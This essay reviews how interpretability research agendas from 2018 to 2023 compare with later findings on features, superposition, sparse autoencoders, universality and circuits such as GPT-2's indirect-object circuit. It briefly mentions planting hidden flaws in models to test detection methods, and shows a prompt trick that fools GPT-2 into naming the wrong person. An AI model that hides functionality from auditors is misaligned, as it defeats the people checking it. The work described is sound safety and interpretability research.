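# How well the interpretability research agendas of 2018–2023 predicted the field's later course

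## What interpretability research is, and how to compare an agenda with what followed

Interpretability research is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks, the programs behind current chatbots and image classifiers. Its researchers want to know which properties of an input a network detects and how it uses them to produce an answer. Some are curious about systems that work for reasons nobody knows. Others worry about safety, because a network can pass every test for reasons that will not hold later. Between 2017 and 2023, mostly from 2018 onwards, researchers and critics published a number of agendas, which set out the questions the field should work on, the methods it should use, and what the work should achieve. Enough has happened by December 2026 to compare those agendas with the field's later course.

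### Inside a trained network

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers of simple units called neurons. A neuron takes the numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes on the total, often after changing negative totals to zero. The weights stay fixed after training. The number a neuron passes on is its activation, which varies with the input. A layer's activations form a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

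Training sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them in many small steps to reduce the error on examples. No programmer chooses them. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) contrasted ordinary software, which people write as explicit instructions, with systems that run on "inscrutable weights". Anyone with a model's file can print every weight, but the file doesn't record what any of them is for. Nanda (2022), in *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found it close to offensive that programs such as GPT-3, a language model from 2020, can handle English when nobody knows how to write such a program by hand. Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, recalls that for decades the conventional wisdom was that understanding these systems was impossible.

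The natural way to start is to note which inputs strongly activate each neuron. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) did this with InceptionV1, an image classifier of about 10,000 neurons, and found many that respond to something a person can name, such as a curve at a certain angle or a dog's head. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. It may be spread across several neurons, and researchers usually think of it as a direction in the space of activations, that is, a particular mixture of neurons.

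Other neurons in InceptionV1 respond to several unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make explanation much harder because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. The usual explanation for these neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic studied superposition in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Bereska and Gavves summarise that work in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024).

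A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that carries out one computation. For example, InceptionV1 has a small circuit for detecting cars, in which a neuron combines signals for wheels at the bottom of its patch of the image and windows at the top. Researchers can test an explanation like this by editing the weights and checking whether the output changes as they predicted.

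Much of the later research relies on a few tools, including linear probes and steering vectors. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a network's activations to detect one property of the input. To build one, a researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the activations, and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour, which tests whether the direction affects the output.

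A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Researchers do not have to specify the features in advance, and work out afterwards what each one seems to mean. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic made the method popular in 2023 with *Towards Monosemanticity*.

### Two communities

The academic programmes began with the person who has to rely on a machine's decision. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, and complained that most evaluation came down to "you'll know it when you see it". Three months later DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, launched its Explainable AI (XAI) programme. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial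 Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes the intended user as someone like an intelligence analyst who must decide whether to act on a system's recommendation.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, thought the DARPA approach was a mistake. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, and that nobody can trust one that matches only 90 per cent of the time. For decisions in bail or medicine, she wanted models simple enough to read without a separate explanation. Rudin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, also objected that recent writers had wrongly grouped the older study of interpretable models under the name "XAI".

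Chris Olah and his collaborators started from pictures of what neurons respond to. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), from Google Brain, was an attempt to combine existing techniques into interfaces for exploring a network. Olah later moved to OpenAI, where he coined the term mechanistic interpretability for research that explains a network's behaviour through its internal computations. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), he wanted to distinguish circuit analysis from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a classification and were then the dominant interpretability method in computer vision.

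This was new in vision, but in 2021 the circuits researchers turned to language models, where academics had been doing similar work since about 2016 and had run a popular workshop since 2018. Many of the newcomers came from outside the study of language, or from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that advanced AI might threaten human existence and that understanding it would lower the risk. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their results on blogs and forums, where many academics never saw them. The academics complained that the newcomers ignored five years of papers. One academic, Jacob Andreas, responded to a 2023 result by saying it was the season "when we reinvent probing again".

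Relations have since improved, partly because the mechanistic side had the money and the students. But the split affected the agendas, because the two communities measured success by different standards, and a result can meet either one and fail the other. DARPA's teams had to show that an explanation helped a user do a task. Olah and colleagues wanted to study networks as biologists study organisms, by making small claims that experiments could disprove.

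### The main agendas

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019) gave the mechanistic programme an explicit safety case in November 2019. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote this summary after long exchanges with Olah. By 2023 people disagreed about whether the programme would prove useful. *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023) argued for it in February, and in August Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published a long critique, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

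| Date | Agenda | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | Doshi-Velez and Kim | Define interpretability and test explanations rigorously, on people where possible |
| May 2017 | DARPA's XAI programme, in Gunning and Aha | Build models and interfaces that end users can understand and trust to the right degree |
| March 2018 | *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* | Combine separate techniques into interfaces for exploring a network |
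| November 2018 | Rudin | Use readable models for high-stakes decisions and stop explaining black boxes |
| November 2019 | Olah's views, in Hubinger | Use interpretability to audit models, design them, give feedback in training, and learn from what they know |
| March 2020 | Olah and colleagues | Study networks feature by feature and circuit by circuit |
| March 2021 | Rudin and colleagues | Ten "grand challenges" for interpretable machine learning |
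| September 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Four safety problems, with the search for hidden functions filed under monitoring |
| September 2022 | *Toy Models of Superposition* | Study superposition in networks small enough to analyse |
| December 2022 | Nanda | 200 problems, graded by difficulty, mainly for newcomers |
| February 2023 | Olah | Look inside networks by mechanistic methods |
| August 2023 | Segerie | Doubt nearly every proposed use of interpretability |
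| October 2023 | *Towards Monosemanticity* | Split a language model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder |

### Four questions to ask of an agenda

An agenda contains several predictions, and some can be right while others are wrong, so it helps to ask four questions separately. Was the problem the right one, so that later researchers had to solve it or find a way around it? Did the proposed method work when other people compared it with a baseline, the simplest existing method for the same task? Was the method later used as promised? Was the predicted timing right?

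We need to judge a method separately from its use because success in one often does not carry over to the other. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguished three kinds of test: tests on a formal stand-in such as sparsity, which need no human subjects; tests with lay people on a simplified task; and tests with experts on the real task. An explanation method could do well on the stand-in and still not help a doctor make a diagnosis. They listed which stand-ins suit which applications as an open problem.

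Timing is the hardest of the four to judge, because few of the agendas contain dates. Hubinger reports that Olah expected plenty of impressive results "over the next few years", which one can at least check. He also reports an undated forecast that networks would become easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level, and then harder as their concepts became alien. To score that forecast, one must first decide when models reached human level and on which tasks.

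Nanda's list chose a good problem but missed the main method later used to study it. It gave a whole category to polysemantic neurons and superposition, and researchers spent much of the next two years on them. But it did not mention sparse autoencoders, the tool most of them used, although the idea already existed. Bereska and Gavves trace it partly to a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey and colleagues. In July 2024 Nanda added a note at the top saying that he no longer recommended the list as a source of problems, and gave this omission as his example. In fairness, he had written the list for beginners and had deliberately left out vaguer directions.

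### Why scoring is difficult

Many of the claims are vague. Olah and colleagues proposed that features are the fundamental unit of networks, that they join into circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks (universality). They meant these claims both as a description of networks and as advice on how to study them. Experiments can refute only the description, since advice can only be more or less useful. Olah and colleagues made bold claims because of the example of Theodor Schwann, whose three claims about cells in 1839 helped found cell biology although the third was badly wrong. But they said that features and circuits "can be rigorously studied and understood" without saying how much understanding would count. The wider field had the same problem, and *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) is largely a review of flawed techniques and the research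 habits that let those flaws go unnoticed.

Saphra and Wiegreffe count four meanings of "mechanistic", from the study of causal mechanisms inside a network to more or less anything that interpretability researchers do. If a linear probe catches a model misbehaving, anyone who counts all study of a model's internals as mechanistic can call this a success for mechanistic interpretability, but anyone who requires a causal account of the computation cannot. Much of the disagreement about whether mechanistic interpretability "worked" comes from this choice of definition, so a fair score has to judge an agenda by the work it proposed, regardless of what the results are called now.

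Hindsight makes it easy to read predictions into old texts. Hendrycks and colleagues did not include interpretability among the four problems they set out in 2021. Under "hidden model functionality", however, they suggested planting flaws in models to check whether detection methods could find them, and predicting a model's capabilities from its weights alone. A reader in 2026 could cite the same page as a forecast of auditing research or as evidence that the safety roadmap left interpretability out. Olah's 2019 views are also hard to assess because Hubinger, who wrote the post describing them, warned that everything in it was his own interpretation of what Olah believed. The best protection against hindsight is to decide what a sentence claimed, and how central it was to the agenda, before looking at what came later.

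The most serious difficulty is that an agenda can bring about what it predicts. Olah openly set out to do this. Hubinger describes Olah's plan to turn machine learning towards understanding its models, either by winning over current researchers or by recruiting neuroscientists and systems biologists. Olah had founded a journal, Distill, partly so that people could build careers on such work. Its series on circuits came with an open discussion channel and small projects for anyone who asked. Hubinger (2020) recommended *Zoom In* to other safety researchers and praised its testable claims as a possible basis for a field.

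Nanda's list had a similar effect on individual projects. He marked the problems he found most exciting and estimated how long each would take. A reader, Jay Bailey, put all the problems on the list into *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, where people could find collaborators and avoid duplicating work. Large laboratories have even more influence. Saphra and Wiegreffe name eleven works from 2024 alone that followed Anthropic's results with sparse autoencoders.

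A large number of papers on a listed problem is weak evidence that the problem was well chosen, because researchers may have worked on it only because it was listed. Critiques can also influence the outcomes they predict. If a critique persuades researchers to abandon a method, the method will produce little afterwards, and the critique will look prescient. Experiments on the networks themselves are better evidence, because an agenda's popularity doesn't affect how many things a neuron responds to. Comparisons with a baseline also help, as does adoption by engineers who need a tool to work and don't care which agenda it came from. None of this evidence shows what the same researchers would have found if they had spent those years on something else.

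Four verdicts are enough for most claims. A claim is borne out if later evidence supports it as worded, and partly borne out if the evidence supports only a narrower version, or supports it for only some of the networks and tasks it covered. It is not borne out if test results went against it, or if its deadline passed without the promised result. It is still open if nobody has run a test that could settle it.

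"Still open" is the easiest verdict to abuse, because a promise without a date can stay open indefinitely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field must solve many problems before many of its benefits can arrive. That may well be true, but a defender of an agenda could say it in any year, and it doesn't justify classing a claim as still open when researchers have already tested it and found it wrong.

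## Claims about features: directions, superposition and universality

In March 2020, *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, made three claims: that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions, that weights connect features into circuits, and that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. Olah and colleagues called all three speculative and accepted that one might prove false, as the third of Schwann's claims about cells had. The claims about features and universality depend on similar evidence, because testing either requires researchers to find a network's features and recognise them when they recur. The claim about circuits raises separate problems.

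### The evidence in 2020

The main example was a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to curves at a different angle. Curves made a useful test case because they are more complex than edges, which most researchers accepted that networks detect, but simpler than ears or cars, which many doubted that networks detect.

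Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what activates the neurons. An image optimised from scratch to activate one of them fills with curves. The photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. Artificial drawings of curves activate it only near that angle, and straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. As a researcher rotates a photograph, one neuron's activation falls and the activation of the next neuron in the family rises. The other three arguments come from the weights. A person can read a method for detecting curves from the weights leading into the neuron. The later neurons that use its output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals. The researchers also set all the weights by hand, following their account of the method, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

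That is good evidence about curve detectors, although, as Olah and colleagues acknowledged, it can't rule out that something else occasionally activates them too. They had much less evidence for the general claim. After spending thousands of hours looking at neurons, they had come to believe that the typical neuron, or in some cases some other direction, was understandable. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers, along with neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and smooth areas on the other.

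### Superposition in three arrows

Polysemantic neurons were the obvious difficulty for the first claim, and an example from InceptionV1 suggested how they arise. In the layer after its car detector, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. This saves a neuron, and later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart because the two seldom appear in the same photograph. Olah and colleagues hoped that someone could "unfold" a network into a larger one with a separate neuron for each feature, or train networks that never mixed features.

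Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in networks small enough to check by hand. The input x is a list of feature values, most of them zero most of the time. The network squeezes the list into fewer dimensions and then tries to recover it:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction assigned to one feature, b is an adjustable constant, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

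Three features can be represented in two dimensions as arrows of length 1, placed 120 degrees apart. The overlap between any two arrows is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −0.5. With b set to zero, an active feature therefore adds 1 to its own read-out and −0.5 to each of the other two.

| Active features | Read-out | After the rectifier |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
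| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it perfectly. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are active, they cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features are rarely active together. If each is active on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others, then about 99 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, so the network can represent the third feature with very little loss of accuracy.

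Elhage and colleagues found that training produces such arrangements on its own. When they gave a network five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As they made the features sparser, it stored more of them. The same network without the rectifier never did this. A space of n dimensions holds only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows mathematically that the number remains exponential even if the network must also read each feature out linearly.

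These results prove that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much of this applied to real networks. They proposed three ways to deal with superposition: train models without it, find the overlapping directions in an ordinary model after training, or combine the two.

### From unfolding to sparse autoencoders

A year later Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the first route, creating models without superposition, had failed. They had expected such models to perform worse but to be useful for research. Instead they found that neurons can be polysemantic even without superposition.

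They explain this with a small calculation. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely options. Its average loss, the penalty for bad predictions, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always has two equally likely options, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.7. Training lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings. This ruled out half of the 2020 hope, at least for language models trained in the usual way.

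The second route worked better. For an activation vector x, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each feature in its dictionary, with the rectifier setting many strengths to zero. If dᵢ is the feature's direction and b is a constant, the reconstruction is:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts the directions, and the rule for computing strengths, to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

when each direction has length 1. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which charges the autoencoder for every unit of feature strength it uses, at a price λ that the researcher chooses. If the price is too low, the autoencoder can use a great many features at once and none need mean anything. If it is too high, the reconstruction leaves out too much. Nothing in the formula rewards features that people can understand, or features that the network uses.

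Bricken and colleagues applied dictionary learning to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons in the part they studied. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and found features for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, among other things. When they replaced the neurons' activations with a reconstruction from 4,096 features, the model kept 79 per cent of the improvement in prediction that those neurons provide. With the largest dictionary, it kept 94.5 per cent. As a control, they trained a dictionary on the model with its weights shuffled. They could make little sense of the resulting features, apart from those for single words or word fragments, so the original features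 did not come from the text alone.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, although many people had doubted that it would work on a large model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the model's middle layer. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word). One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the dictionary's training data contained only text. When the researchers held this feature at ten times its maximum strength, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. For 82 per cent of the features they sampled, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, so a search through the neurons would not have found them.

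The dictionaries were also incomplete. Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60 per cent of them. About 65 per cent of the entries in the largest dictionary never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to capture something mentioned once in a billion tokens. They thought that extracting every feature at every layer by these methods would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had. The hope of unfolding polysemantic neurons has therefore been partly fulfilled, because researchers can now extract many readable features from a commercial model, though not all of them. In 2020 they could only hope to do this. These results don't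 establish whether the features are more useful than what simpler methods produce.

### Are features directions?

Whether a network appears to represent features as directions depends a good deal on which features one looks for. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone were right only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which looked like evidence against directions. Probes for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent were right 99 per cent of the time. The network did use directions, but they represented whose stone it was rather than its colour.

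This rescued the claim but also shows how hard it is to refute, since a defender can always propose another feature. Lee and colleagues therefore separate a strong version, that all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, that some are. Counterexamples can refute the strong version, but the weak one is nearly impossible to refute, and they doubt that it deserves to be called a hypothesis. Most of the literature relies on the weak version anyway. They count two new papers using the term "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025, many of which assume the hypothesis to justify probes, steering vectors or sparse autoencoders.

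The best-known counterexample is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024). They call a two-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation can split it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude do, or into parts that never occur together, like breeds of dog. To find such features, they grouped similar directions in sparse autoencoders' dictionaries and looked at the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week lay around a circle in calendar order, and so did the months. By intervening on the activations of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that these models use the circles to do arithmetic with days and months.

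Olah replied in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* that the team's earlier definition had combined two ideas. One was that each feature is one-dimensional. The other was that features behave linearly, meaning that they add up and that scaling one changes its intensity but not its meaning. He cared much more about the second idea. A circular feature is compatible with it, provided that the circle lies roughly at right angles to other features. He also suggested that it would be evidence of a truly continuous feature if a model represented midnight on Tuesday as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday.

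In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran a very similar test. They moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation for a weekday around the circle at constant speed and measured the effect on the model's output. The output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days, as one would expect from seven separate states. When they gave the model sentences with clock times, the time of day moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as the time of day did. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour at which the model expected a train to leave. Pushing it by the same amount in a direction outside the circle, derived from sentences about early and late times, changed the prediction by one or two hours.

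The later experiment directly conflicts with Engels and colleagues' report that the circle reflects a continuous notion of time, and it is the more thorough on that point. It makes the days of the week look rather like the breeds of dog. However, the seven directions still lie in order in a single plane, which a list of seven unrelated features would not capture.

Other counterexamples are harder to reconcile with the claim that features are directions. Lee and colleagues cite work on a recurrent network, an older type of language model, that stores a token's position in concentric shells. If distance from the centre encodes the position, scaling the activation changes its meaning, and even Olah's looser definition fails. They also cite a study in which researchers found directions in two language models for relations that come up often, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer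 ones, such as a company and its chief executive.

*Zoom In* claimed without exception that features are directions, and Olah loosened the definition only after counterexamples had appeared. The claim as originally worded has therefore held up only in part. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the strong version is "almost certainly false" for current language models, but that for some features a direction is a good approximation over a useful range. The more casual belief that the typical neuron is understandable has held up less well. By 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that clean neurons seemed rare in large language models.

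### Is there one true list?

The word "fundamental" in the first claim is as problematic as "directions". If features are the basic units of a network, there should be a definite list of them, and different methods should find the same list. Bricken and colleagues declined to say whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, and most of the later complications bear on that question.

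The first problem is feature splitting, in which one feature in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. In the model Bricken and colleagues studied, a dictionary of 512 features had one base64 feature, a dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. On Claude 3 Sonnet, one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. The splits can mark real distinctions. Of the three base64 features, one responded mostly to letters, another mostly to digits, and the third to strings that decode into readable text, a pattern the researchers didn't recognize at first. But if each larger dictionary divides features further, it's unclear which one lists the model's basic units.

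Absorption is a related problem. The sparsity penalty is lower when one feature is active instead of two, so a specific feature can come to encode information that a general one would otherwise represent. A feature for words beginning with S might fail to activate on "snake" because the snake feature already includes that information. Anyone who relied on the general feature as a detector would miss such cases for no visible reason.

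Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the best recent case that a definite list of features exists in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of a few items from one large dictionary, and show that under suitable conditions a smaller dictionary can match it exactly only by using at least twice as many items on some inputs. They also show that a dictionary too small to hold every item should recover the most common ones first. Features in small dictionaries should therefore persist in larger ones, and general features lost to splitting should return once the dictionary has room for both the general and the specific features.

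They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in every larger size. Some general features disappeared and then returned. This is encouraging, because the theory could have failed both tests. But about 30 per cent of the features didn't persist, and the tests didn't cover chat models. The largest dictionary had about 1/250 as many features as the one for Claude 3 Sonnet.

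A stricter test is to train an autoencoder twice on the same activations, changing only the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with dictionaries of about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, and only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary should be treated as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a list of what the model truly uses. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4 per cent of features had a unique match under another seed.

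In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that features reappeared much more often. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and on average a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* used the same similarity threshold, so the threshold can't explain its lower result. Its requirement that matches be unique can't explain much of the gap either, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that pairing features one to one gave almost the same answer. The models and training details differed, and either could matter.

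Gerasimov and colleagues also found that most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable ones tended to respond to fragments of words or to punctuation, and deleting them did little harm. The model's predictions suffered less than when stable features were deleted, even when the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to allow for how seldom they activate. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space, though they divided it differently, which suggests they aren't just random noise. Some individual entries in a dictionary are still artefacts of a particular run, and an interpretable label doesn't show which ones.

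The last complication is that the dictionaries are incomplete. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Sonnet's activations, so up to about a third was missing. Figures such as Bricken and colleagues' 79 per cent can also make the method look better than it is, because they use as a baseline a model that has lost those neurons' output entirely. In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq prefers to measure the error by how much training it would undo. He extrapolated that a language model with one of the best autoencoders then available inserted into it usually predicted text about as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This way of measuring the error is less misleading, although his estimate is informal and the methods have since changed.

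The claim that features are the fundamental unit of neural networks is still open. Tests have given mixed results. Researchers have found a stable core of features in the models they examined, but nobody has shown that this core accounts for everything those models do.

### Universality

The experiments with random seeds test the autoencoder on a single network, whereas universality is about different networks. Bricken and colleagues compared two networks directly by training a second one-layer model from a different random start and fitting a dictionary to each. For every feature in the first model, they found the feature in the second whose activations correlated most closely with it across a large set of texts. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they did the same with neurons. Superposition would explain the difference, because two networks can represent the same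 features but pack them into neurons differently.

However, the two models had the same design and training data, and Bricken and colleagues called this the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. Features with similar activations can also have different effects. The activations of two features that respond to an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE had a correlation of 0.98, but their direct effects on the models' possible next words were negatively correlated. Most of that disagreement concerned words the models would never have chosen, so it may not matter much.

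Some evidence comes from networks that differ more. Bricken and colleagues found counterparts for many of their features in earlier reports on other models. The circle of weekdays appears in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which three different organisations trained. Gupta and colleagues found the seven separate states in all three models they examined, although in GPT-2 XL the pattern was clearest for movement along the circle. Peng and colleagues varied the text used to train the dictionaries and found that 26 to 59 per cent of features matched between pairs of collections. With principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, the match rate was mostly zero and never above 15 per cent. Each comparison was within a single network, but the results do rule out the possibility that dictionaries merely reflect the text chosen to train them.

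The evidence against universality is mostly indirect. If two autoencoders trained on the same network share only 30 per cent of their features, a poor match between two networks is very weak evidence that their features differ, because the mismatch could come entirely from the autoencoders. Lee and colleagues add that findings about directions hold for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature, and that new models keep replacing the ones researchers have studied.

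Universality has partly held up for features. Some features recur across quite different networks, as Olah and colleagues suspected, and the evidence for this is no longer anecdotal. The most ambitious version of their claim was a "periodic table of visual features" that would hold across models, and none of these results comes close. For circuits, they had asked for proof that the same weights connect the same features in several models, which none of these studies attempted to provide. They also said in advance that if universality failed, the work could continue, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

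### What was supposed to follow

*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) described what the work on superposition was meant to make possible. It appeared in May 2023, five months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. Olah expected features to fall into families, so that a model with millions of them could still be intelligible, much as a database is. He hoped to map features by their connections and to use particular circuits to explain large-scale facts about training. His most ambitious hope was that a complete list of features might let researchers support safety claims such as "a model will never lie", which ordinary testing cannot establish. He called this idea highly speculative and said that it required solving both superposition and the problem of scale.

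Fourteen months later, in "The Next Five Hurdles", one of Anthropic's July 2024 notes, he wrote that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem. He thought there had been very significant progress since then, and he now saw five further hurdles. The dictionaries missed most features. A single feature could be spread across several layers, so an autoencoder trained on one layer would not find all of it. Features could also overlap across attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. Overlapping features create accidental connections, known as interference weights, which are mixed in with the useful ones. Even a perfect dictionary would contain too many features for people to read. Templeton and colleagues had described similar obstacles in May.

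Olah was still optimistic. He thought people could work on these problems in parallel, because they didn't block one another in the way that superposition had blocked everything. His hope that features would turn out to be organised has also been partly borne out. In Claude 3 Sonnet, features with similar directions had related meanings. The features near the Golden Gate Bridge feature included ones for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a San Francisco park, and the features around immunology fell into groups for diseases, immune responses and vaccines.

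Strictly, the safety hope is still open because its condition has never been met, and in the same July notes Olah gave a reason to think it might never be. The dictionary for Sonnet contained features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but the model had also learned about small coffee shops and street corners. He estimated from this that the model had at least a hundred times more features than the roughly 13 million the team had found. The rarest might be impossible for any dictionary to recover, and he compared them to dark matter. A later note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread raised a second doubt, suggesting that a mechanistic analysis of a whole model may be possible only if researchers can safely ignore interference weights.

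## Claims about circuits: reverse-engineering and scale

The second claim in *Zoom In* was that weights connect features into circuits, and that people can rigorously study and understand circuits too. Many of the connections turned out to be orderly, though Olah and colleagues had expected them to be messy. InceptionV1's curve detectors, for example, get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The weights from an early curve detector to a later one form a five-by-five grid, in which the large positive weights follow the shape of the curve. There were also many smaller weights whose role nobody understood.

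In 2019, Olah saw interpretability as reverse compilation, which he hoped would turn a trained network back into code that people could read, according to Hubinger's post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines, but it would be faithful to the network. Most other interpretability work tried to approximate what a network does in particular cases. Olah thought people could produce such code with enough effort, even if that meant inspecting every neuron.

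These claims should be judged separately, because explaining how a network does one task is evidence for the claim about circuits but provides little evidence about whether anyone could write out the whole network as a program.

### One circuit, step by step

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known circuit in a language model. The model is GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. It gives the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3 per cent of the time. A simple method would be enough: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

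Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the model's output. They ran the model on a sentence but, along one route through the network, replaced one head's output with its output on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell sharply, the head mattered on that route. They then looked for earlier heads that influenced it and repeated the process. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

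| Class of heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|
| Previous token | At "went", record that the word before it was "John" |
| Duplicate token | At the second "John", look back to the first one and signal its position |
| Induction | At the second "John", look back to "went" and send much the same signal |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", pick up this signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
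| Name mover | At the final "to", look back to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | Push against the name that the name movers copy |
| Backup name mover | Copy the name if the ordinary name movers are missing |

To check the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with an average value. The circuit alone kept 87 per cent of the model's preference for the right name. They also used the circuit to find a way to fool the model. Since the model relies on spotting the repeated name, they added a sentence that repeated "Mary" as well. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from under 1 per cent. They admitted that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit.

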